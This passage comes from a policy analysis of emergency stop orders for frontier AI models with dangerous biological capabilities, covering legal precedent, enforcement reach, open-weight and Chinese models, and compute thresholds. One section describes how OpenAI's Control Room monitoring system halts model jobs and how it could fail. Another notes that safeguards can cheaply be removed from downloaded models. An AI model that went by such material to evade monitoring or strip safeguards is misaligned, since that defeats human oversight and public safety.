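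| **Duration** | Until the company resolves the problem | Until the laboratory corrects the deficiencies (over 8 months for the Army) | No end date (20 months) | Until the NRC changes the order | Until the danger has gone |
| **Who lifts it** | Usually the FDA division director | The program | FAA | NRC | Inspector, review commission or court |
| **Review** | Inside the FDA | Written appeal to the health secretary | Federal appeals court | NRC hearing officer, usually within 15 days | Independent commission, then a court |

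None of these orders expires on a fixed date, so the FRONTIER Act's limits of 45 and 90 days are unusually favourable to the company. The Act's first stage of review is less favourable to the company than the one for mines, because the Secretary of Commerce would choose the hearing officer.

Officials in all five fields can act on modest evidence, and courts and companies have largely accepted this. This is partly because most of these businesses already hold a licence or registration and knew its conditions when they applied. Frontier developers have no such licence, so a stop order would change their relationship with the government more.

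### Withholding research money

The government can also stop research by refusing to pay for it. In October 2014, after a series of accidents in federal laboratories that year, including the possible exposure of dozens of CDC workers to anthrax, the Obama administration paused new funding for certain experiments on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. The pause covered work reasonably expected to make these viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The administration asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily.

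The pause initially affected 21 projects. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) soon let 10 resume, after scientists complained that officials had halted useful work such as developing mice in which to test MERS treatments. The other 11 waited until December 2017, when the NIH lifted the pause and the health department introduced a system for reviewing such proposals. Critics of the research thought this system was too secretive. In 2023, Congress's auditors found that the system did not explain clearly enough when an experiment was "reasonably anticipated" to create a more dangerous virus.

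In May 2025, President Trump ordered a broader stop. He ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries that he considered hostile or poorly supervised. He also suspended such research in the United States until his science office wrote a new policy. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. By July, the NIH had suspended dozens of projects, *Nature* reported. Microbiologists objected that the order's definition was vague enough to cover routine work on existing diseases. Officials missed the order's 120-day deadline for writing the new policy.

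Both episodes show how easily a pause can outlast its justification when nothing forces officials to decide. They also show the limits of withholding federal funding, because a privately funded laboratory could continue its work. Frontier developers raise their money from investors and customers, so a funding pause would hardly affect them. It could have more effect on developers of biological design models, many of whom work at universities that depend on federal grants.

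### Acting before a hearing

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits the federal government from depriving anyone, including a company, of property without due process of law. Due process normally means notice and a chance to respond before the government acts. Courts make an exception for emergencies because other people could die while the owner waits for a hearing.

The Supreme Court applied that exception broadly in *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950). Officials had seized 11 shipments of a food supplement because they believed a booklet sold with it misled buyers. The distributor argued that it should have had a hearing before the officials reached that conclusion. The Court held that when only property is at stake, it is enough for the owner to get a hearing and a court's decision at some stage.

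The case also raises the risk of misuse. The trial court had found that the government brought so many separate actions in order to harass the company, and Justice Robert Jackson dissented because of that finding. The majority accepted that officials might abuse their discretion but did not think the Constitution required a judge to approve each seizure first.

In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors immediately halt surface mining that endangered the public. The Court relied on the statute's reasonably specific standards for inspectors and on a mine operator's right to ask for temporary relief, get an answer within five days, and then seek review in court. It accepted that inspectors would sometimes make mistakes, and considered whether the procedure as a whole was fair rather than whether every order was right.

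Review after a stop must be prompt. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Court allowed New York to suspend a racehorse trainer before a hearing, but held the suspension unconstitutional because the law did not guarantee him a prompt hearing afterwards. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), it allowed up to 90 days for a decision on a suspended bank official. That case was easier for the government because a grand jury had already indicted the official.

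Under these precedents, the FRONTIER Act's hearing would probably be fast enough, since a decision is due within 30 days of the request. The Act's limit on court review is more doubtful, because a developer could raise only constitutional objections in court before a final order. Congress could largely remove that doubt by letting a judge grant temporary relief within a few days if the Secretary lacked adequate evidence.

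The Constitution limits officials much less when they fail to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Court held that judges should generally presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. If the Secretary ignored a finding that a chatbot could guide a novice through making a pathogen, a citizen probably could not get a court to intervene. Congress can overcome the presumption by requiring officials to act, as it does with mine inspectors, rather than just allowing them to.

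### Whether the government can compel reports

The privilege against self-incrimination protects only individuals, so a company cannot refuse to report an incident on the grounds that the report might incriminate it. But the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak.

The best argument for compulsory reports is that businesses regularly have to give the government facts. Drug companies report side effects and manufacturers report accidents. In 2011, a federal appeals court rejected an investment firm's free-speech objection to disclosing its holdings confidentially to the Securities and Exchange Commission, partly because the public would not see them. A report that a named filter stopped working on a particular day is the same kind of factual disclosure.

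Developers' best reply is that some AI reports would require them to state opinions. A company asked to assess its model's "catastrophic risk" has to take a position on a question that divides scientists and politicians. In 2024, another appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech and disinformation. It held that the law probably compelled the companies to express views on controversial subjects.

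Courts would probably uphold a requirement to file a short confidential report of events and test results. A duty to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk is more vulnerable to legal challenge, although the developer writes the assessment itself and can explain its doubts. A legislature that wanted to avoid such a challenge would ask for facts, such as test results, and let officials judge how dangerous the model is.

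### Whether restricting a model restricts speech

The Supreme Court has not decided whether a model's answers are speech. If they are, an order that blocks them before anyone can read them may be a prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional. In 1971, the Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, despite the government's national security claims.

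Developers can argue that people use chatbots to learn, write and discuss ideas, and that the First Amendment protects readers as well as authors. The Supreme Court said in 2011 that creating and distributing information counts as speech. An order to stop discussing virology would also single out a subject, and courts review such rules most strictly. On this view, the government should punish people who build weapons and leave everyone else free to ask questions.

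The government can argue that it would be regulating what a product does, not an idea someone wants to express, because no one at the company chooses the words of each answer. In an early ruling in a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined in 2025 to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The Supreme Court also upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Court assumed that the law affected speech but accepted the government's concern about data collection, which was unrelated to what users said.

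The closest precedent for restricting dangerous technical knowledge is inconclusive. In 1979, a federal judge barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge thought wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war. The government dropped the case about six months later, after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on the merits.

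An order banning only dangerous biology answers is a better choice than a complete shutdown. The ban restricts speech by subject, which a shutdown does not, but a shutdown would also stop millions of harmless conversations. Preventing mass death is as strong a reason as a government can have, so courts would mainly ask whether the ban went further than necessary. An order against training a model or running it internally would raise weaker free-speech objections, since the public is not yet reading the model's answers.

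If courts did treat model outputs as speech, the procedure would have to change too. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a film censor to go to court promptly and prove its case there. A 45-day provisional order with little access to a judge would be vulnerable under that rule. Anthropic's draft, which would make the government persuade a court first, would be much safer from legal challenge.

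### Guarding against both misuse and inaction

Many safeguards reduce the risk of an unjustified stop or of failing to stop a real danger, but increase the other risk. A high standard of proof prevents officials from punishing a company on a pretext, but it also gives a timid official a reason to wait. An expiry date ends a bad order but may also end a good one. A rule that keeps an order in force during a challenge has the opposite effect, because it protects good orders but also prolongs bad ones.

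The most useful safeguard against both is a law that sets a trigger in advance and requires officials to decide once it is met. For example, if two independent laboratory studies found that a model gave novices substantial help with a listed task, the law could require the Secretary, within five days, either to restrict the model or to send Congress written reasons for not doing so. Officials could not easily ignore such a finding, and they would have to explain themselves if they restricted a model without one. In December 2018, the FAA had a forecast of more crashes, but no rule required it to act on one.

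An independent reviewer also helps guard against both unnecessary stops and inadequate action, provided that more than one side can appeal. The mining law lets the people in danger challenge the lifting of an order, but not an inspector's failure to issue one. An AI law could go further by letting a licensed assessor or a designated public health official ask for review if the Secretary refused to act or ended an order too soon. The reviewer would need security clearance because the biological evidence could not be made public.

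Technical staff should make a written recommendation before the decision, as long as this doesn't delay an urgent order. Political leaders could still overrule it, but inspectors and judges would have a record that they did. The law should also require officials to compare the model with its rivals, to guard against political misuse. If five companies' chatbots gave the same dangerous help and the Secretary restricted only the one whose chief executive had criticised the President, the Secretary would need a very good explanation. The First Amendment already prohibits retaliation for criticism, but a company can rarely prove an official's motive without such a comparison.

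### What transfers poorly to widely used software

A mine inspector who sees a cracked roof can close off the area beneath it, but a dangerous AI capability has no such location. The nearest equivalent is a biology filter, which also shuts out harmless users, as with Fable 5.

Repairs to an AI model are also harder to check. After Boeing changed its software, test pilots could fly the aircraft through the conditions that had caused the crashes. A developer can show that its new filter blocks a known way around the safeguards, but not that nobody will find another. Officials would therefore have to specify a test the model could pass, such as withstanding attacks by expert testers for a fixed number of hours.

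The other regimes also make allowances for people who depend on the product. Aircraft already in the air could land, and patients can stay on a drug if stopping would harm them. A hospital that uses a chatbot to sort its messages also needs a few days to find a replacement, but an attacker could use the chatbot during that time. In most cases, officials could block biology answers immediately and phase out the rest of the service only if the block failed.

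Scale may be the biggest difference. Airlines were flying fewer than 400 Boeing 737 MAX aircraft when regulators grounded them, and passengers could take other planes. When the TikTok law took effect in January 2025, the app had about 170 million American users. It was offline for less than a day. President Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce the law and repeatedly extended that instruction over the following year, although Congress had passed the law with large majorities and the Supreme Court had unanimously upheld it. An official asked to withdraw a chatbot with even more users would face the same pressure not to act, and the pressure would be strongest for the most popular models.

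## Which models and copies can an order reach?

An official who resists that pressure still has to find someone who can switch the model off. The developer can do it if the model runs only on its own servers, but nobody can once thousands of people have downloaded the model. The table lists the main cases, roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Where the model is | Who would have to obey | What an order could achieve | What it would miss |
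|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer's own servers** | The developer | Stop all use, or only answers about biology | Answers that users have already saved |
| **Cloud providers' servers** | The developer and every provider | The same, once every provider has acted | Possibly copies on a customer's own computers |
| **Inside the company only** | The developer, its staff and affiliates | Stop or limit training and staff use | Possibly a stored copy that nobody is using |
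| **In a thief's hands** | The thief, who will not | Very little | The stolen copy |
| **Released with open weights** | The developer, and perhaps download sites | End official downloads | Every copy that people already have |
| **Made abroad** | American companies that use it, if a law covers them | Keep it out of some American businesses | Use abroad and private use at home |

### Models under a company's control

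When a model runs only on its developer's servers, every question passes through machines that the developer controls. The developer can refuse all questions, or only those about virology.

Many models also run on other companies' computers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own cloud services, so an order that only Anthropic obeyed might leave the model available through all three. Under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, an order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. Federal courts use almost the same words for injunctions. A cloud company that kept serving the model could face the same fines as the developer, but only if it had actual notice, so the Secretary of Commerce would need to send the order to every provider. A customer with a licensed copy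 on its own isolated computers could argue that it was acting for itself and was not bound.

Unless the Secretary says otherwise, an order also covers altered versions of the model, such as one that the developer has compressed, retrained or merged with another. It extends to any later model trained substantially on the halted model's outputs. Without these clauses, a developer could make a trivial change and release the model under a new name. But developers often use one model's outputs to train the next, so unless the Secretary wrote an exception, an order against one chatbot could delay its successor even if the successor had no dangerous biological capabilities.

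A company can easily carry out an order against a model that only its staff use, but officials would struggle to check that it had. No customer would notice if a research team kept running the model, so officials would depend on the company's logs, an outside assessor or an employee willing to speak up. A specialist laboratory could still test a chatbot that the public could not use, because giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment under the act.

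The act has a gap for models that nobody is using. Its definition of catastrophic risk mentions storing a model, but the emergency power covers only development, deployment and internal use. The Secretary could bar a company's staff from running a dangerous model until the company improved its security. If the company stopped using the model but left its parameters on a poorly protected server, it might have fully complied. Congress could fix this by extending the emergency power to storage.

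### How a company would carry out an order

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system behind the 35-second halt that the company reported in November. The system tracks research jobs that request output from a model, whether for training, evaluation or data processing. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, finds that it does not, and refuses the request. The delay occurs because the software stores permissions briefly instead of checking each one afresh. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the system works again.

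OpenAI built Control Room to stop jobs in its own research. A government order would name a model, so OpenAI would have to find every job that used that model or an altered copy of it, which requires a reliable record of which models came from which. Control Room also works by refusing output, so OpenAI would probably need another way to stop the first stage of training, when a model learns from stored text and doesn't have to generate any.

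Control Room does not cover products for customers. OpenAI says those services run on a more centralised system with its own procedures for taking a model down, according to 凤凰网. A regulator could test both mechanisms by telling the company, without warning, to halt a harmless test job and timing how long the halt takes.

### Stolen and open-weight models

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to report the theft of a frontier model's parameters, but a stop order would then be nearly useless, because it would bind the developer, and halting the developer's original does not stop the stolen copy. Criminal investigators and cloud companies could do more. The largest models need many specialised chips, so a thief without a data centre might have to rent one, and its owner could look for the stolen model. That would not work against a foreign intelligence service, which would have its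 own data centre.

For an open-weight model, an order's reach depends mostly on whether it comes before or after release. Before release, an order could forbid the download and still let the developer offer the model as a chatbot, because the FRONTIER Act allows restrictions on particular channels of access. The act also gives releasing parameters as an example of a substantial modification, a change that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. After release, the developer can delete its own download page, and a site such as Hugging Face might have to do the same if it received the order, but people who already had the model could go on sharing it.

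People who have downloaded a model could remove its safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of doing this to one recent Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing. A developer can repair a weak biology filter on its own servers, but not on somebody else's laptop.

### Chinese models in American companies

On 20 November 2026, the committee published that finding in a joint report with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The two Republican chairmen had spent seven months examining why American companies use Chinese open-weight models, and found that the models were cheap, easy to adapt and competitive with leading American systems. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, used the models for customer assistance, coding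 and taking inventory.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one, and Airbnb ran its customised models on servers in the United States.

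Those arrangements would make a stop order hard to apply. The FRONTIER Act covers developers in "interstate or foreign commerce", which might include a Chinese company, but American officials could not easily make that company obey or pay a fine. They could reach Airbnb, but Airbnb could reply that it had no dealings with the developer and so was not acting in concert with it. Many Chinese models may also fall below the act's computing threshold. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, took roughly 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, about a thirtieth of the threshold. Newer models are bigger, but an American regulator would have trouble checking how much computing their training took.

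The Commerce Department can also prohibit the use of information technology from countries it considers adversaries. In 2024 it banned sales of antivirus software made by the Russian company Kaspersky. A similar ban on a Chinese model could bind American businesses directly. Slashdot reported in July that some government departments already ban Chinese models, but companies remain free to use them.

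Officials would then have to find the model. The chairmen point out that a company can download a model once, rename it and build it into products that do not disclose its origin. They compare this with equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment, which is easier to find because inspectors can see it. The report recommends keeping better track of which models are running, and developing American open-weight alternatives. American alternatives would reduce dependence on China but not the biological risk, since a dangerous American model would be just as hard to recall once people had downloaded it.

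### How far open models lag in biology

There is little evidence on this gap for general-purpose models, and it is old. In August 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI retrained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology, to see what a malicious user might achieve. The copy did worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI had released less than four months earlier, and was only slightly better at biology than other open models. This suggests that open models lagged closed ones by at least several months at the time. Both gpt-oss-120b and o3 are far weaker than today's best models.

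According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that the newest model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen conclude that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. Any developer may find it harder to catch up in biology, because a model can practise hacking on software that gives immediate feedback, whereas laboratory results are slow and expensive to obtain.

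For biological design models, there may be no real gap to measure. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,107 tools, which found that 82.5% of the 57 most advanced had at least one open-source component. It also found no correlation between how open a tool was and whether it had capabilities relevant to misuse, so developers were not generally keeping the riskier tools closed.

### Why computing thresholds miss biological design models

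Evo 2 shows how far such a model can fall below the legal line. Its largest version has about 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about nine trillion DNA base pairs. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each parameter and each piece of data:

6 × (40 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (9 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

Evo 2's training compute is about 2% of the 10<sup>26</sup>-operation threshold in the FRONTIER Act and the state laws, and about a fifth of the European threshold. But it is roughly 22 times the 10<sup>23</sup>-operation threshold for biological models in President Biden's 2023 order. Evo 2's developers would have had to report if that order had still been in force when they released the model in February 2025, but it had been revoked a month earlier.

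Training a chatbot takes far more computing than training a genome model such as Evo 2, because the chatbot has to learn law, poetry, programming and everything else its users ask about. Lowering the general threshold enough to cover Evo 2 would therefore bring in many chatbots with little biological capability. The FRONTIER Act would not allow this anyway, because the regulator can only raise the threshold.

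The requirements for broad training data and general output are a second obstacle. Evo 2 was trained on genomes from all domains of life, which a biologist might call broad, but it outputs DNA sequences rather than essays or computer code. The act requires that a model be "designed for generality of output", and a court would probably not find that Evo 2 was.

The act also leaves unclear whether an organization that fine-tunes a frontier model must report incidents, and Congress should clarify this. Suppose a university takes an open-weight chatbot trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and retrains it on virology data using a few rented chips. The act counts computing from both the original training and later changes. On one reading, the university has now trained a frontier model and must report incidents as a large company would. On another, only the computing that the university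 itself paid for counts, so the most dangerous version of the model has no regulated developer.

An order also may not cover every part of a combined system. If a chatbot operates a protein design tool for its user, the Secretary could restrict the chatbot, but anyone able to use the tool directly could still do so.

### Rules based on capability or training data

Chan and colleagues favour capability thresholds, with stricter duties for models with more hazardous capabilities. They would focus on traits linked to large-scale harm, such as a pathogen's ability to spread, cause disease or evade immunity, because a novel sequence is not necessarily dangerous. This approach would rightly base legal duties on hazard, but it would rely on biology tests that are still immature.

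A rule based on training data is easier to apply, because a developer can say before training begins whether it will use sequences from viruses that infect people. But the Belfer Center paper describes three large public databases of viral sequences, so the rule could apply to any graduate student who downloaded from them. It would also have to cover later retraining, or a developer could leave the data out and let someone else add it, as happened with Evo 2. And it would miss dangerous models that weren't trained on viral sequences. Chan and colleagues describe one, built for drug discovery, that researchers repurposed within hours to propose tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules.

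Either approach would burden useful research that needs data on dangerous viruses. During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists used protein models to predict how the virus would escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Others have since used a protein model to design more stable versions of a protein from H5N1 bird flu.

The cost depends on how many tools the law covers. If each assessment cost $200,000 (an invented figure), assessing all 1,107 tools would cost about $221 million, and assessing the 57 most advanced about $11 million. A sensible law would require every developer to submit a short declaration about training data, and only a few to complete a full assessment. The assessment would have to come before release, since many of these tools are open. An American law would still not bind the many developers who work abroad.

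### Customers who depend on a withdrawn model

An order that reaches a model also affects the businesses built on it. After the worldwide shutdown of June 2026, Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* that companies were having to plan for the sudden loss of a model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised them to find out how much their products and internal tools relied on one.

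Replacing a model can take much longer than switching it off. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, according to IANS. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act can last only about a quarter of that time, so a business in that position might still be replacing the model when the order lapsed.

Customers had an easier option in June because Anthropic kept all its other models available. Many could use an older model while they waited, though it performed worse and required some retesting. A regulator could ask large developers to maintain a fallback model that had already passed the biology tests. The FRONTIER Act requires every order to include a timetable for compliance, which would let the Secretary phase in a withdrawal, but the Act doesn't require the Secretary to consider customers.

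### Whether users would simply go elsewhere

A customer who has lost one model without warning has a reason to prefer one that nobody can withdraw. Opponents of stop orders therefore argue that an order moves users to foreign or open-weight models without reducing the danger. Fortune (2026) reported just after the June shutdown that the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a platform that offers many companies' models, were all Chinese. Those models had become the most used before the shutdown could have had much effect, which suggests that price mattered more than politics.

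The order probably moved some users away from Anthropic, but OpenRouter's traffic figures can't show how many. Anthropic's share of that traffic fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6% two weeks later. It had been 19.1% the week before the release, though, and Zhipu launched a popular new model at the same time as the shutdown. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models more easily than most customers can.

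When ordinary users switch to other models, the loss is commercial, but the effect on biological danger depends on what a would-be attacker would use instead. Suppose, with invented figures, that a novice's attempt to make a pathogen succeeds 1 time in 1,000 without AI, 3 times in 1,000 with a leading closed model whose safeguards have failed, and 2 times in 1,000 with the best open model. Halting the closed model would then remove half of the added danger, even if every attacker switched to the open one. If there were ten attempts a year and open models took six months to catch up, the order would prevent 0.005 successful attacks on average. If an outbreak would cost $1 trillion, that reduction is worth $5 billion.

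On the same figures, an order would backfire if the closed model's safeguards held the rate to 1.2 in 1,000, because driving attackers to an open model without safeguards would raise it to 2. The developer of a closed model can also see suspicious requests, ban the account and warn the authorities, but nobody else sees what a person asks a model running on their own computer.

Supporters of stop orders can also reply that a delay is more valuable if someone uses it to reduce the risk. In six months, the developer could repair its safeguards, other companies could test their models for the same weakness, and DNA synthesis companies could tighten their screening. None of this would happen automatically, and six months is too short to prepare vaccines against every plausible threat.

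The benefit of an order therefore depends heavily on how far the model is ahead of anything that people can download. Officials could measure that gap every few months by giving the best open-weight and closed models the same biology tests, with safeguards removed from both. The tests would share the weaknesses of all current biology tests, but the Secretary would at least know before signing an order whether the same help was already free to download.
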